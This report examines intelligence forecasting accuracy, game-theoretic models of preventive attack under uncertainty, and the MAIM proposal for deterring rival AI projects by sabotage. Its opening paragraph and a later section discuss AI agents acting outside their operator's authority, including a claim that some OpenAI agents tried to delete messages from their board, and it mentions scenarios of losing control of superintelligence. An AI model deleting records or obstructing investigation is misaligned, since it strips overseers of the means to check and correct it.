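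The Sverdlovsk outbreak is the nearest parallel to an AI acting outside its operator's authority. An accident gave outsiders a glimpse of a hidden programme, and the government responsible denied it for more than a decade. An AI company could likewise blame an outside hacker for an intrusion by its own agents. Unlike anthrax spores, though, AI agents might interfere with the investigation. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to delete messages from their board.

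## Measured accuracy of analysts and forecasters

A single wrong forecast proves little about the analyst. If an event given an 80 per cent chance does not happen, the analyst may have judged badly or been unlucky. Researchers therefore score hundreds or thousands of judgements together.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match results. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events an 80 per cent chance, about 80 per cent of them happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose a rival developer releases a new model in 30 per cent of months. An analyst who says "30 per cent" every month has perfect calibration but no discrimination. An analyst who says 60 per cent before every month with a release and 40 per cent before every month without one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

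The *Brier score* reflects both skills. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a single forecast of 80 per cent:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens, or (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50 per cent every time. The analyst who always says 30 per cent would average 0.21, and the colleague would average 0.16.

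### Canadian analysts and NATO officials

The most encouraging results come from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for a unit that advises senior Canadian officials. They gave each forecast a numerical probability, which appeared only in the internal version of the report. Two experts from outside the unit later judged the outcomes.

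The forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent 94 per cent of the time, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts erred mostly by being underconfident. Mandel and Barnes calculated that changing every 75 per cent to 90 and every 25 per cent to 10 would have improved the forecasts' calibration. The analysts were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

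These results leave out about a third of the analysts' unconditional forecasts. The analysts had written only "could" or "might" in some, and had worded others too vaguely for the experts to tell whether the event had occurred. Mandel and Barnes checked the effect of leaving these out by giving the missing probabilities and outcomes middling values, and the score worsened only to between 0.09 and 0.10. But this is a mild test, because a forecast can score no worse than 0.25 when its outcome is coded as halfway between true and false.

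The questions may also have been easy. One forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months, and an analyst can get many such forecasts right by assuming that nothing will change. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored another 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. The analysts did as well on their reports' key judgements as on the rest, which makes easy topics a less likely explanation. Comparing the analysts with someone who always predicted no change would be a stronger test.

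Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each estimated how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two-thirds would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time.

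The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they read. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. Analysts may therefore think a covert AI project more likely when a minister asks whether a rival has one than when the minister asks whether the rival's whole programme is in the open.

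The two groups did very different work. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they specialised in, consulted colleagues, and had to defend their forecasts to a manager. They also chose what to forecast, so they could avoid subjects they had little information about. Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, often about matters outside their jobs. A forecasting tournament described in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) provides some independent evidence that working methods matter, because people who had training in probability and worked in teams tended to forecast better.

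The Canadian and NATO studies can't show how much of the difference between their scores, 0.074 and 0.280, comes from the people, their working methods or the questions. If a survey contains many statements with surprising answers, even sensible people will look overconfident. The scores therefore don't establish that Canadian analysts are nearly four times as accurate as NATO officials.

Studies of American estimates are smaller, and their results are also mixed. According to Friedman, Nicholas Miller scored 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that analysts were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts on various subjects and found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others. Their method required readers to translate written reports into probabilities. *Too soon to tell*, a critique of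 their study, points out that these translations were strongly correlated with the readers' own forecasts, so the translations may not have measured what the reports meant.

An official who receives an estimate needs to know whether the analysts behind it tend to be overconfident or underconfident. Friedman advises treating something that seems likely as closer to 60 per cent than 90. Suppose an official applied this advice to a unit like the Canadian one and cut a forecast of 75 per cent to 60, when such events happened about 90 per cent of the time. The official's odds would be 1.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, too low by a factor of six. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that agencies could cause underconfidence themselves, because their training teaches analysts to avoid overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence.

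Friedman found that brief training helps people who are overconfident. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about the errors of earlier participants averaged a score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better). Even the trained group would have done better, scoring 0.25, by assigning a 50 percent probability to every statement.

### What "likely" means

Most intelligence reports express probability in words instead of numbers, and readers may not interpret the words as the analysts intended. In March 1951 an American estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The head of the State Department's planning staff had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that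 had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

The board had agreed on a phrase but not on the probability it meant. The forecast also cannot be scored fairly. No attack came, so its Brier score would be 0.04 if the phrase meant a 20 per cent chance and 0.64 if it meant 80 per cent.

Kent proposed a table of standard terms for probability, but colleagues he nicknamed the "poets" thought it gave language a false precision. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark later surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in 1976 with printing percentages in two of its main product lines.

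American agencies now have an official scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, ties seven sets of terms to ranges. ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Kent's ranges were different:

| Directive 203 | Range | Nearest term in Kent's table | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
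| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

On this scale, "almost certainly" in the 2025 threat assessment's claim about China's AI strategy means a probability of at least 95 per cent. The directive also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 Iraq estimate was among the estimates that used terms of confidence without explaining them.

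The scale helps only if analysts follow it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Analysts often write "likely", but readers can't be sure they mean 55 to 80 per cent. Standard terms also don't improve the underlying judgement. Friedman had some officials answer using a similar official list of terms, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time.

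### Forecasts of AI progress

Researchers have scored many public forecasts about AI, mostly from people outside government. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people predicted how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These are some of their median forecasts:

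| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on mathematics, but underestimated hacking skill by 20 percentage points and revenue by almost half. Some thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny. Those forecasters were therefore predicting both what the models could do and what the companies would report. An agency that forecasts a rival's published results has the same problem, and should estimate the rival's capabilities and its willingness to report them separately.

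Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangers would rise. The median forecast was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. The largest error was on the last of these, which is the most dangerous capability, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

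Panels of established experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, reported in 2025 that specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) had underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent results suggest that the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress. The panel's members disagree a great deal, and some made forecasts much higher than the median.

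Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that the quantities it had predicted were advancing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, for instance, the best model reaches 85 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

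The group graded itself, and its 65 per cent figure also depends on how the predictions are combined. The figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The grade for one important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, depends on which prediction counts as the original. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown on a graph the group had shared, but the graph contained an error, and progress was at 104 per cent of the pace that the group's model implied.

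How far the scenario was a forecast is also debatable. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its overall timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing, so grading its pace is reasonable, but it would be unfair to assume the team considered every detail likely.

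One of those details matters for estimates of rivals. The scenario puts a leading American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the group now thinks the gap between the top American companies is zero to two months. The group overestimated the leader's advantage even though it follows the industry closely.

Accuracy over one year doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust, because forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still draw long-term conclusions from them that differ by decades. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. Half of Epoch's 421 forecasters expected something at least as demanding by 2030. The Epoch forecasters who expected it by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions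 as those who expected it later.

### Estimates that nobody has scored

No public study has scored intelligence agencies' estimates of AI capability. Agencies could be keeping such scores in secret, but Friedman says American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, for fear of exposing analysts to excessive criticism. Every group he surveyed told him this kind of feedback was new to them.

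Most forecasts that researchers have scored concern ordinary political events whose outcomes soon became public. The tournament in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* collected more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, but on only 199 events. Estimates of the compute in a covert project, or of how many agents a rival is running, may never be checked against a public answer. Some would eventually become checkable, perhaps because a developer released its model or a defector talked. Those are likely to be the easier cases, so a good record on them would be weak evidence of accuracy about programmes that stay hidden.

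Miller's nuclear study is the closest comparison, because it covers secret programmes and technical progress. The analysts it examined improved with experience, and analysts of AI have had much less time to learn from their mistakes. They could learn faster by making forecasts they can check soon. Before each major Chinese release, for example, an agency could record the probability that CAISI will place the new model within six months of the best American ones. The agency could usually check its forecast against CAISI's tests within weeks or months. This wouldn't measure how well it estimates unreleased models, but an agency that was badly overconfident about released ones would have good reason to doubt its other estimates.

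## Models of preventive attack under uncertainty

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of a rival's AI would not rule out war. A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a government might launch one because it knows exactly how fast the rival is growing. Uncertainty can cause war in other ways, such as by leading a government to attack a programme that doesn't exist. Political scientists have modelled both possibilities mathematically, mostly with armies or nuclear weapons in mind.

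### A promise the rising state can't keep

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide whatever they are disputing in a way that leaves both better off than fighting. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from reaching that agreement or trusting it.

His model of preventive war has two players, a rising state and a declining one. In each period the rising state demands a share of the disputed stake, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake for good. Neither state has private information, and both know the current odds of victory and how those odds will change.

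Suppose, with invented figures, that the stake is worth 1 a year and that both states value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. Holding the whole stake for ever is then worth 10. The rising state would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 70 per cent chance from next year on. A war would cost the declining state 2.

- If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5.
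- If it waits, the rising state can demand 90 per cent of the stake from next year, because the declining state would by then get no more by fighting. Even if the rising state hands over the entire stake this year, the declining state's total is only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

The declining state therefore attacks. Yet there is a deal that both would prefer. If the declining state kept 60 per cent of the stake permanently, that would be worth 6 to it and 4 to the rising state, which could expect less than 3 from a war today. The trouble is that the rising state would have every reason to tear up the deal next year, and no court or police force could stop it. This is a *commitment problem*. In general, the declining state attacks if:

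δp₂ − p₁ > C × (1 − δ)²

Here δ is the weight on next year's income, p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and C is what a war costs the declining state. In the example the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02. If the rising state's chances were going to grow only from 30 to 35 per cent, the left side would be 0.015 and there would be no war.

A declining state may attack because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, as Fearon puts it, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. A government might likewise strike a rival's data centres because it expected to lose every later negotiation, even if it didn't believe the rival would ever use AI against it. Better intelligence about the rival's intentions wouldn't help much, since even a rival with modest aims would use its new bargaining power.

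These models depend on the rising state being unable to commit itself in advance. Fearon notes that it may be able to avoid this problem by giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers sometimes allowed one another compensating gains for this reason. A state gaining strength through AI might do something similar by sharing chips or access to an AI model, if the recipient could rely on keeping them.

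Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism underlies the other commitment problems Fearon describes, such as attacks to gain the advantage of striking first. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. That conclusion holds only if the shift in power is very large. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash instead ask what would follow if the people who expect such a shift are right.

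Historical evidence partly supports the mechanism. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army, which made them more willing to risk war. But at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so Fearon thinks it is hard to argue that the preventive motive alone caused the war.

### Attacking after finding nothing

In Fearon's model, the rising state grows whatever anyone does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If its adversary could see every investment, the state would expect to be attacked as soon as it began investing, so it wouldn't begin. War becomes possible when the state might be able to invest undetected.

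Their basic game has two players, a state that may arm and a stronger observer. The state decides whether to pay for a secret programme that will make it stronger in the next period. The observer then receives a signal that reveals an existing programme with some fixed probability and never reports one that doesn't exist. After receiving the signal, the observer either attacks or makes a peaceful offer.

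The difficult case is when the observer finds no sign of a programme. If it never attacked in that case, the other state would be tempted to start a programme and hope to escape detection. But if the other state always started one, the observer would always attack. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably. The state sometimes starts a programme, and the observer sometimes attacks despite having found nothing, so some attacks hit a state that has no programme.

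The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix show how this depends on detection. Suppose a finished programme would transfer 100 from the observer to the other state, the programme costs 10, and a war wastes 20. These figures are invented:

| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the state starts one | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 83% | 64% |
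| 80% | 56% | 72% | 31% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | None |

The chances of war are unrealistically high because the programme costs so little compared with the prize, so they should not be read as forecasts. How they change with detection is more interesting. Better detection makes war less likely and mistaken war much less likely, which Debs and Monteiro prove in general. But between the first two rows it also makes the state *more* likely to arm, because the observer is more reassured when it detects nothing and so attacks less often. Once detection reaches 90 per cent, a one-in-ten chance of gaining 100 no longer exceeds the programme's cost of 10, so the state gives up arming and the observer has nothing to fear.

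The 2003 invasion of Iraq partly fits the model. The United States attacked without conclusive evidence and found no active programme, but American analysts also had false reports, such as Curveball's, which the model excludes.

The result depends on the threat of attack being able to change the decision to pursue the programme, which is doubtful for much of AI. A company may build a large data centre because it expects customers to pay for it, and the extra cost of using part of it for a covert project could be small. In the first row of the table, cutting the programme's cost from 10 to 5 raises the chance of war from 83 to 92 per cent.

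In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how capable their rivals are, and that a faster, more transparent race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Debs and Monteiro's model supports Kreps on the value of transparency, but Fearon's doesn't, because its states go to war even though they know everything. Which model applies depends on whether a government could realistically stop its AI programme to avoid an attack, or the growth would continue anyway.

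### Waiting until a programme is nearly finished

Neither model provides much guidance on when to attack. In Bas and Coe (2016), *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, the observer estimates how close a rival is to a bomb and updates that estimate over many periods.

The players are a nuclear-armed observer and a rival without nuclear weapons. In each period the observer either attacks or offers a division of the disputed issues. The rival can reject the offer, which means war, or accept it and then decide whether to work on a bomb. In the simplest version, the rival has to overcome two technical hurdles to build one, and success at each depends partly on luck. The observer sometimes learns whether the rival is working on a bomb and sometimes learns what stage it has reached. When the observer doesn't learn the stage, it has to estimate it from the time that has passed.

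Suppose a rival must clear two hurdles to build a bomb and, as long as it keeps working, has a 20 per cent chance each year of clearing the one it faces. The observer gets no reports but would notice a nuclear test. If it sees no test, its estimate of the chance that the rival has only the second hurdle left rises from 17 per cent after one year to about 38 per cent after three and 50 per cent after five. If the rival had a 40 per cent chance of clearing the first hurdle each year, the estimate would pass 50 per cent after two years. A reliable report that the rival was still at the first hurdle would reduce either estimate to zero.

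The observer usually waits, because attacking an early programme is expensive and may prove unnecessary. It attacks if it learns that the rival is nearly finished, or if it has gone so long without news that it won't risk waiting longer. An attack prompted by a lack of news can be a mistake. Crises rise and fall as reports arrive, and sometimes the rival gets a bomb before the observer expects it. Of two similar programmes, one can end in war and the other in peace because one had a lucky year or one report arrived in time.

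One odd implication is that a more skilled rival can be less likely to end up with a bomb, because it is more likely to be attacked. Another is that better monitoring makes mistaken wars rarer, because the observer has less need to act early, but may raise or lower the total number of wars. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the article warns that measures against proliferation, including sabotage and better intelligence, may discourage some states and encourage others. One possible reason is that slowing a programme through sabotage makes the observer less suspicious, so the rival can continue for longer without being attacked.

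The same estimates affect bargaining. In another paper, Bas and Coe find that a deal to stop a programme is most likely when the work is rudimentary or when the observer thinks it is almost finished, and least likely in between. The late deal has to be more generous, even though the observer enforces it with the threat of immediate conflict and not just sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse the early one and keep working. A government that announced it would negotiate only with the most advanced AI programmes could give its rivals the same incentive to keep working.

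The model depends on both sides knowing what counts as a bomb, roughly how fast the rival can progress, and when it has succeeded. AI development has no agreed final stage, and a developer can keep its best system to itself. An observer might therefore attack after the shift in power it wanted to prevent, or keep preparing to attack long after the danger had passed.

### A threshold for attacking

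A much simpler calculation shows how an intelligence estimate could tip a decision. It leaves out bargaining and treats the choice as attacking now or never:

attack if p × s × L > K

Here p is the probability that a dangerous project exists, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is the loss that stopping it would prevent, and K is the loss from attacking. All the figures below are invented.

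Suppose L is 100, K is 20 and s is 0.5. The attacker breaks even when p is 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 40 per cent. It begins with a prior of 10 per cent and receives a report with a likelihood ratio of 4, which by Bayes' rule raises p to 31 per cent. What happens next depends on the second report and on L:

| Evidence | p | L | Threshold | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 31% | 100 | 40% | No |
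| Two independent reports | 64% | 100 | 40% | Yes |
| Two reports from one source | 31% | 100 | 40% | No |
| One report | 31% | 200 | 20% | Yes |

An analyst who failed to notice that two reports came from the same informant would move the government from the third row to the second, although nothing about the rival had changed. Even when the reports are independent, 36 out of 100 attacks made at a probability of 64 per cent would be on a rival with no dangerous project.

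The last row is more troubling because it involves no new evidence. One minister may put the harm to the country from losing the AI race at 100 and another at 200, and they will disagree about attacking even if they accept the same report. If someone puts L at 1,000, the threshold falls to 4 per cent, and the government would attack on the original 10 per cent prior, without any report.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. With two independent reports, attacking now has a net value of 0.64 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 12. Suppose the government could wait a month for conclusive evidence, with a 10 per cent chance that an attack would by then be too late. It would attack only if the project was real, so waiting would be worth 0.64 × 0.9 × (50 − 20), or about 17. Waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above 37.5 per cent. This is roughly why Bas and Coe's observer does not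 attack an early programme.

Another difficulty is that p depends on what the attacker is expected to do. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the observer follows the same rule and attacks always work. In equilibrium, the other state starts a secret programme just often enough that an observer who sees no sign of one has a suspicion exactly at the threshold. An analyst who estimated the prior from a period when attacks were unthinkable could be badly wrong once a government began threatening them.

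### Showing strength and hiding it

Uncertainty about a state's capabilities can do great harm, but the state may be unable to remove it by telling its rivals what it can do. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. These estimates were incompatible, and Russia's confidence made it unwilling to compromise. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and if Japan had explained its plan to convince them, the plan might no longer have worked.

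In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long examine this trade-off for secret military capabilities. A state gains political advantage from a capability only if others know about it, but revealing it gives the adversary a chance to find a countermeasure. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary could respond effectively.

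Both conditions can be applied to AI that finds flaws in software. A state could prove its skill by breaking into a rival's network, but the rival would then repair the flaw. Losing one flaw hardly matters if the AI can find a new one every week, but a state with only three good ones would probably not use one this way. It could instead publish test scores, which would show skill without identifying any flaw, although a rival might suspect that the tests were easy or the scores false.

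Showing strength can prompt a preventive attack as well as countermeasures. If a rival is considering such an attack, proof of a powerful AI raises its estimate of p and perhaps of L. The demonstration might deter a rival that fears retaliation but provoke one that thinks it is about to lose its last chance to act.

### Inspections that reveal targets

An outside inspection can reassure a rival more credibly than a boast or a denial. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to establish that a state is keeping the agreement, but what they see may also make that state easier to attack. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both would save money by disarming. The paper's online appendix shows that the main results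 also hold when both sides may arm.

In the threshold example, an inspection could make things worse. Suppose inspectors find nothing wrong at a data centre but learn where its power lines, cooling pipes and emergency generators are. This raises an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the threshold from 40 to 25 per cent. If the clean result is convincing, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the probability of a dangerous project falls from 31 to 18 per cent and an attack is still not worthwhile. If the inspectors saw so little of the computing that the ratio is only 0.9, the probability falls only to about 29 per cent, which is above the new threshold, so the clean inspection has made an attack worthwhile.

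Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is an especially bad case for inspection because its civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often work in the same way. Checking what a cluster is doing could expose both trade secrets and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware, and shut out those that refuse. This might reduce how much inspectors need to see, but it would be of little use against a covert project, whose owners would have no reason to label it as military.

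Inspectors can check something useful without learning everything about a building. The trade-off would be milder if a device could confirm how chips were being used without revealing the work or the site's layout. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes Vaynman's argument that arms control stays rare despite its benefits, but that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make it possible.

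### How far the models apply to AI

The usual models assume that states know more about the coming shift in power than they probably do. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that must estimate future power from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than the usual models predict. A state that isn't sure it will decline has less reason to risk a war today. Uncertainty can therefore prevent wars as well as cause mistaken attacks, and both effects could be present in a rivalry over AI.

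Models that give the declining state only two choices may also overpredict war. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, the declining state doesn't know whether the rising state's interests conflict with its own, but it can contain the rising state in limited ways short of war. Containment reduces what a hostile state could gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, that evidence is enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. Restrictions on chip exports might work this way, but they would also give the restricted state a grievance, so its later cooperation, or lack of it, would be hard to interpret.

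The cost estimate is probably the weakest part of the threshold example. K was 20, which might cover the attackers' losses and some diplomatic damage, but not retaliation. A 10 per cent chance of retaliation costing 500 would add 50 to K, making it 70. Attacking would then make no sense even if the project certainly existed, because p × s × L could not exceed 50. With L at 200, the threshold would be 70 per cent instead of 20. A small and very uncertain probability of retaliation can therefore matter more than anything the agency has learned about the rival's AI.

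In another essay from the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or defend itself perfectly against them. If he is right, K is high whenever an attack on a nuclear power might escalate, and L is lower than many people assume, because a country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion. But Karl Mueller explains in his essay that leaders act on what they believe, so one who wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise the country's nuclear weapons may attack anyway.

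Estimates of s deserve similar suspicion. A project that its owners have worked hard to hide probably has copies of its models elsewhere, so the evidence that raises p may also be a reason to lower s. An attack might also delay a project by a year rather than end it, and so avert only part of L.

There is little evidence that leaders reason as carefully as the models suggest. Fearon would expect a rational government to raise its estimate of a rival's strength when the rival bargains hard. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He suggests that ordinary limits on human reasoning may explain disagreements about military strength better than secret information does.

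An AI acting outside its operator's authority fits these models only in part. If it runs on the operator's own computers and the operator can stop it by switching them off, K might be 1 instead of 20, and the threshold would be 2 per cent. Acting on a weak report would then be sensible, because a false alarm would mean little more than some lost work. If the AI is running in a rival state's data centre, K is still 20 for anyone who attacks the building, and the rival might also retaliate. The rival's government may want the AI stopped just as much, so sharing the evidence with it might be more likely to succeed than an attack. That isn't an option in Fearon's model, where the rising state and the source of the danger are the same player.

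## The dispute over deterring a rival's AI project by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for states to deter one another from starting AI projects by making it known that they are ready to attack such projects. If the deterrent works, no attack is needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) set out the proposal. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google.

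### What MAIM asks of intelligence agencies

The proposal is about superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had such an AI, it might develop weapons that no rival could resist. If that state lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would rather disable the project than wait to see which happened, and that a state expecting sabotage would not try for dominance. They offer this as both a prediction and advice. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents wrote that they expected MAIM to become "the default regime".

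The threatened responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on assets unrelated to AI. A state would start with the mildest response, which would give the rival a chance to back down. Under the proposal, states would also tell one another what would provoke them, and build data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people.

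The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either side could still devastate the other after being attacked. But while a radar operator only has to detect missiles already launched, a state under MAIM has to judge an unfinished project in another country and act before anyone can be sure what it would have produced.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that states can do this. They say that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI laboratories is poor enough for a capable state to obtain their information.

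For the threat of sabotage to deter a rival, a state has to be able to learn that the rival's project is dangerous early enough to stop it. The rival also has to believe that the state would find out. Even excellent surveillance doesn't deter a rival who is unaware of it, but a state that proves how much it can see may lose its source.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a state values a finished project at G and would spend C on it. Let a be the chance, as that state sees it, that its rival would notice in time and act. Let s be the chance that the rival's attack would stop the project, and P any punishment beyond the loss of the project. The state goes ahead if:

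(1 − a × s) × G > C + a × P

Suppose, with invented figures, that G is 100, C is 10 and s is 0.8. If a is 0.9 and the rival threatens only the project, the left side is 28 and the right side is 10, so the threat fails. The rival would have to add a punishment worth more than 20. If a is 0.5, the punishment would have to exceed 100. A state can therefore make up for poor intelligence with a harsher threat, but a false alarm then does more harm.

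### Arnold's objection

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can observe one another well enough. His article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He argues that chips, compute and data centres may be poor indicators of how close a rival is to superintelligence. He thinks intelligence agencies should also track talent, energy, new algorithms, model architectures and ways to learn from less data.

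Arnold gives one example of overestimating a rival and one of underestimating it. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. American sabotage could then provoke retaliation even though China's project had posed no threat. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new architecture, and China would reach superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it. The threat of sabotage would not deter Chinese leaders if they expected American agencies to miss such an advance.

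Arnold's main historical example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American policymakers. It is good evidence that agencies can overlook a rival's progress, but weaker evidence that they would overlook a decisive lead, because R1 only roughly matched OpenAI's o1. His longer list of things to watch would help less than it seems to, since new algorithms leave hardly any trace outside the laboratory. He admits that even a complete list might not be enough.

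A fast breakthrough makes this worse, because the developer might use it, or lose control of it, before rivals clearly understood what was happening. Arnold thinks each government would know the other faced this problem and would start to think it should attack first, since the other side might suspect it of being close to a breakthrough and attack. That could happen even if neither side was close.

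The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, each decentralised to some degree, plus several in allied European countries. China may find spying easier, because American laboratories guard their secrets badly and American society is open. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, although their open-weight models reveal a good deal. If China could see much more than the United States could, American threats would be less believable than Chinese ones, and deterrence would hardly be mutual.

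Closer spying might reduce these errors, but it is itself provocative. A government that finds a foreign agent inside a laboratory can't easily tell whether the agent came to measure the laboratory's progress or steal its work. Arnold also expects states to understate their progress to avoid sabotage. Analysts who suspect this may treat reassuring evidence as deception, as American analysts did with Iraq.

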